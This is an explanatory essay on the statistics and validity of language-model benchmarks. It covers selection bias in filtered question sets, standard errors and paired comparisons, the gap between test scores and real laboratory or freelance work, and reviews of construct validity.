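Suppose two equally good models each have a 50% chance of answering any of 100 questions correctly. The builders run the first model once and keep only the 50 or so questions it missed. If they report that run, the first model scores 0% on the questions they kept and the second scores about 50%. The first model would also score about 50% if they ran it again, because some of its original misses were bad luck.

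*K-BrowseComp* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), a Korean counterpart to BrowseComp, allows a comparison between questions filtered to be hard for models and questions without that filter. People wrote and checked 300 questions. One asks for the thirteenth poem in the tenth collection of the poet whose work appears in question 29 of a 2018 mock university entrance exam. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote another 268 candidates by working backwards from Korean web pages. The researchers kept the 100 that passed three checks, one of which required that GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash both fail the question.

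| Model | Written by people (300) | Written by a model and filtered (100) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45.67% | 26% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 30.67% | no score |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.67% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 30.00% | 22% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.33% | 17% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 12.00% | 15% |

GPT-5.4-mini ties for second place on the first question set. Lee and colleagues gave it no score on the second set because the filter had removed every question it could answer. A score of zero would have made it look like the weakest searcher in the table.

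The scores of the other models are harder to interpret. GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek by almost 16 points on the first set and by four points, or four questions, on the second. The filter probably lowers strong models' scores more, since they would have solved many of the questions that the two filtering models solved, while weak models would have solved few of them. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini also come from the same company and may fail on the same questions. But the filtered questions are also longer, and a third of them are about science and academia, compared with 7% of the others, so it is unclear how much of GPT-5.5's drop comes from the filter.

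People found the filtered questions easier, if anything. Four Korean speakers had half an hour for each question and could use search engines but no language models. They solved 1 of 30 questions from the first set and 8 of 30 from the second, filtered set, a difference that would arise by chance about once in 40 times. GPT-5.5 solved 15 and 11 of the same questions. As with HotpotQA's hard questions, the difficulty is relative to certain models. Lee and colleagues sensibly report the filtered set as a stress test and keep it out of the main score.

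### What a few points on 200 questions can show

Sampling error applies to every score, filtered or not. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger set of possible questions. For answers marked right or wrong, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured score and the score on the larger set, is:

standard error = √(*s* × (1 − *s*) ÷ *n*)

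A score of 60% on 200 questions has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 53% to 67%.

Comparing two models on the same questions gives more information than comparing their two averages. Suppose model A gets 120 of 200 right and model B gets 112, a gap of four points. The gap could arise in either of these ways:

| Both right | Only A right | Only B right | Both wrong | Probability of a gap this large by chance |
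|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | 8 | 0 | 80 | under 1% |
| 82 | 38 | 30 | 50 | about 40% |

In the first case, A correctly answers every question B does, plus a few more. In the second, the models disagree on 68 questions, and a lead the size of A's would often arise by chance. Average scores can't distinguish the two cases, so Miller asks researchers to publish the question-by-question differences.

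Test designers can also calculate the smallest gap that a test would reliably detect. For two models scoring near 60%, with the moderate agreement that Miller uses in his examples, a test of 200 questions would detect a gap of about 10 points four times in five. With HotpotQA's 7,405 development questions, the detectable gap falls to about 1.6 points. Many current search tests have between 80 and 350 questions, so a three-point lead on one of them is usually too small to show that one model is better.

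Asking each question several times reduces the variance of a benchmark score. If a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions, asking each one four times halves the variance. Even unlimited attempts would remove only two-thirds of the original variance, because the score still depends on which questions were chosen. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites another of Miller's worked examples, in which extra attempts lowered the smallest detectable gap from 13.2% to 7.5%.

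Questions that share a passage, as SQuAD's do, provide less information than the same number of independent questions, because a model that misreads the passage may get every question about it wrong. On DROP, a reading test with the same structure, accounting for this correlation tripled the standard error.

A tie near the top of a benchmark's scale is poor evidence that two models are equally good. In the search tests by Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues, GPT-6.1 Sol missed only 11 of the 204 HotpotQA questions and four Total Recall QA questions, so even a much better model could answer only that many more correctly. Some of the missed questions may also have faulty gold answers, which would leave even less room for improvement.

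How much this uncertainty matters depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalised accuracy. ExecutiveGov summarises the first as performance on one fixed set of questions and the second as estimated performance on a broader population of similar questions. "GPT-5.5 answered more of these 300 questions" is a claim about benchmark accuracy and needs little statistical analysis beyond repeated runs. "Models can reason over several documents" is a claim about generalised accuracy. For that claim, readers should treat Miller's margins as the minimum uncertainty, because HotpotQA's questions are not a random sample of all questions that need several documents.

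### From answering questions to doing the work

A score can be accurate, precise and free of selection effects, and still provide little information about practical work. In biology, the two can be compared directly because researchers have tested both models on questions and people who used the models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading reasoning model outscored 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult practical questions.

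Zhang and colleagues gave novices written and computer-based biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could use language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models working alone often did better than the novices who used them, so the novices did not make full use of the models' ability.

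*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested novices in a physical laboratory. In the summer of 2025, the study randomly assigned 153 novices to work for eight weeks with either the internet alone or the internet and language models. The main outcome was completing a core sequence of laboratory tasks, which 4 of 77 people (5.2%) did in the model group and 5 of 76 (6.6%) did in the internet group.

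With nine completions in total, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also tended to get further through the intermediate steps.

Both studies used models from about mid-2025, so differences between the models can't explain much of the gap between a fourfold gain on computer-based tasks and a small, uncertain gain in lab work. The participants and tasks also differed, and Zhang and colleagues had only 57 participants. Still, the most likely explanation is that help with questions carried over well to other questions but poorly to hands-on work. Neither result shows what the much stronger models of late 2026 would do.

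The gap was also wide for work done entirely on a computer, which might seem closer to question answering. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects, mostly real past jobs, in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. A professional had completed each project, in a median of 11.5 hours. Human evaluators compare the agent's files with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as the commissioned work. The researchers first tried detailed rubrics, but found that a design could satisfy every criterion and still fall short of professional standards.

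In October 2025 the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects, when the researchers described the hardest knowledge tests as close to saturated. Judging by the knowledge tests, someone would have expected a much higher completion rate, while the 2.5% might have led them to wrongly expect slow progress. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%.

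The index marks a whole project as pass or fail, so the formula for long answers also applies to it. If a project had 20 parts that all had to be right, the success rate on each part would have to rise from about 83% to 96% for the pass rate to rise from 2.5% to 41.3%. Real projects don't divide so neatly, but the calculation shows how a moderate gain in reliability could turn nearly useless work into work that clients accept. Mazeika and colleagues anticipated this and added a second measure, in which evaluators compare two agents' attempts. This measure showed steady improvement while the pass rates were still near zero.

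### What 445 benchmarks leave out

Benchmark papers often lack evidence connecting a score to a claim about ability. In a review by Bean and colleagues, 29 experts found that about 78% of the papers defined the ability they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

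These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently read a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.52. The review covers only leading conferences, so it leaves out tests that companies publish elsewhere.

The review ends in eight recommendations, which the researchers try out on GSM8K, the set of grade-school math problems:

- **Define the ability.** GSM8K's builders say that its difficulty comes from both reading and logic, and the reviewers would measure the two separately.
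- **Measure only that ability.** Slips in arithmetic can hide good reasoning, so the test could accept an unevaluated expression as an answer.
- **Choose representative questions.** Rewording the problems would show whether a model depends on a particular phrasing.
- **Acknowledge reused material.** GSM8K's problems were new, which avoids the issue.
- **Prepare for leaks.** Models score clearly lower on freshly written problems of the same kind, so some had probably seen the originals. The reviewers suggest keeping some questions secret.
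- **Use statistics to compare models.** GSM8K's builders did, reporting the spread over several runs.
- **Analyse the errors.** They did not, though later researchers sorted the mistakes by type and used the results to improve models.
- **Justify the claim.** The reviewers accept GSM8K as a test of school math and want a better argument before anyone calls it a test of logical reasoning.

To claim that a multi-hop test such as HotpotQA measures "reasoning over several documents," its builder would have to say which other tasks should become easier for a model whose score rises, and then check some of them. Only 31.2% of the papers in the review compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting.

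### The case for short tests as early indicators

Short-answer tests are still useful for tracking progress because they are cheap enough to run on every new model with thousands of questions. Using more questions is the simplest way to reduce sampling error. By comparison, the laboratory trial involved 153 people for eight weeks, and each project in the Remote Labor Index needs a trained human evaluator.

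Short tests can also show progress earlier. The best agent on the Remote Labor Index completed 2.5% of the projects, or about six, too few to rank it reliably against its rivals. In experiments by Du and colleagues, TriviaQA scores rose almost perfectly in step with falling training loss from the start (rank correlation −0.996), while MMLU and GSM8K scores were still flat. The harder tests alone would have shown no progress during that period.

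Several short tests together are more informative than one, as convergent validity implies. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* treats each score as a mixture of a hidden ability shared across tests and error specific to that test. If a model's score rises on only one of several math tests, leaked questions or training aimed at that test become more likely explanations than a real gain in ability.

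Using short tests as early indicators is open to the objection Wei raised about smooth measures, that an indicator is valuable only if it predicts something. The record so far is mixed. In 2025, high scores on biology questions coincided with large gains for novices on written problems but little measurable gain in the laboratory. Scores on knowledge tests neared their maximum before scores on the Remote Labor Index began to rise, as expected of an early indicator. But once test scores are at their maximum, they would look the same whether the index went on to reach 41% or stayed at 2.5%. A short test can give warning only while its scores have room to rise, so researchers have to keep replacing old tests with harder ones.
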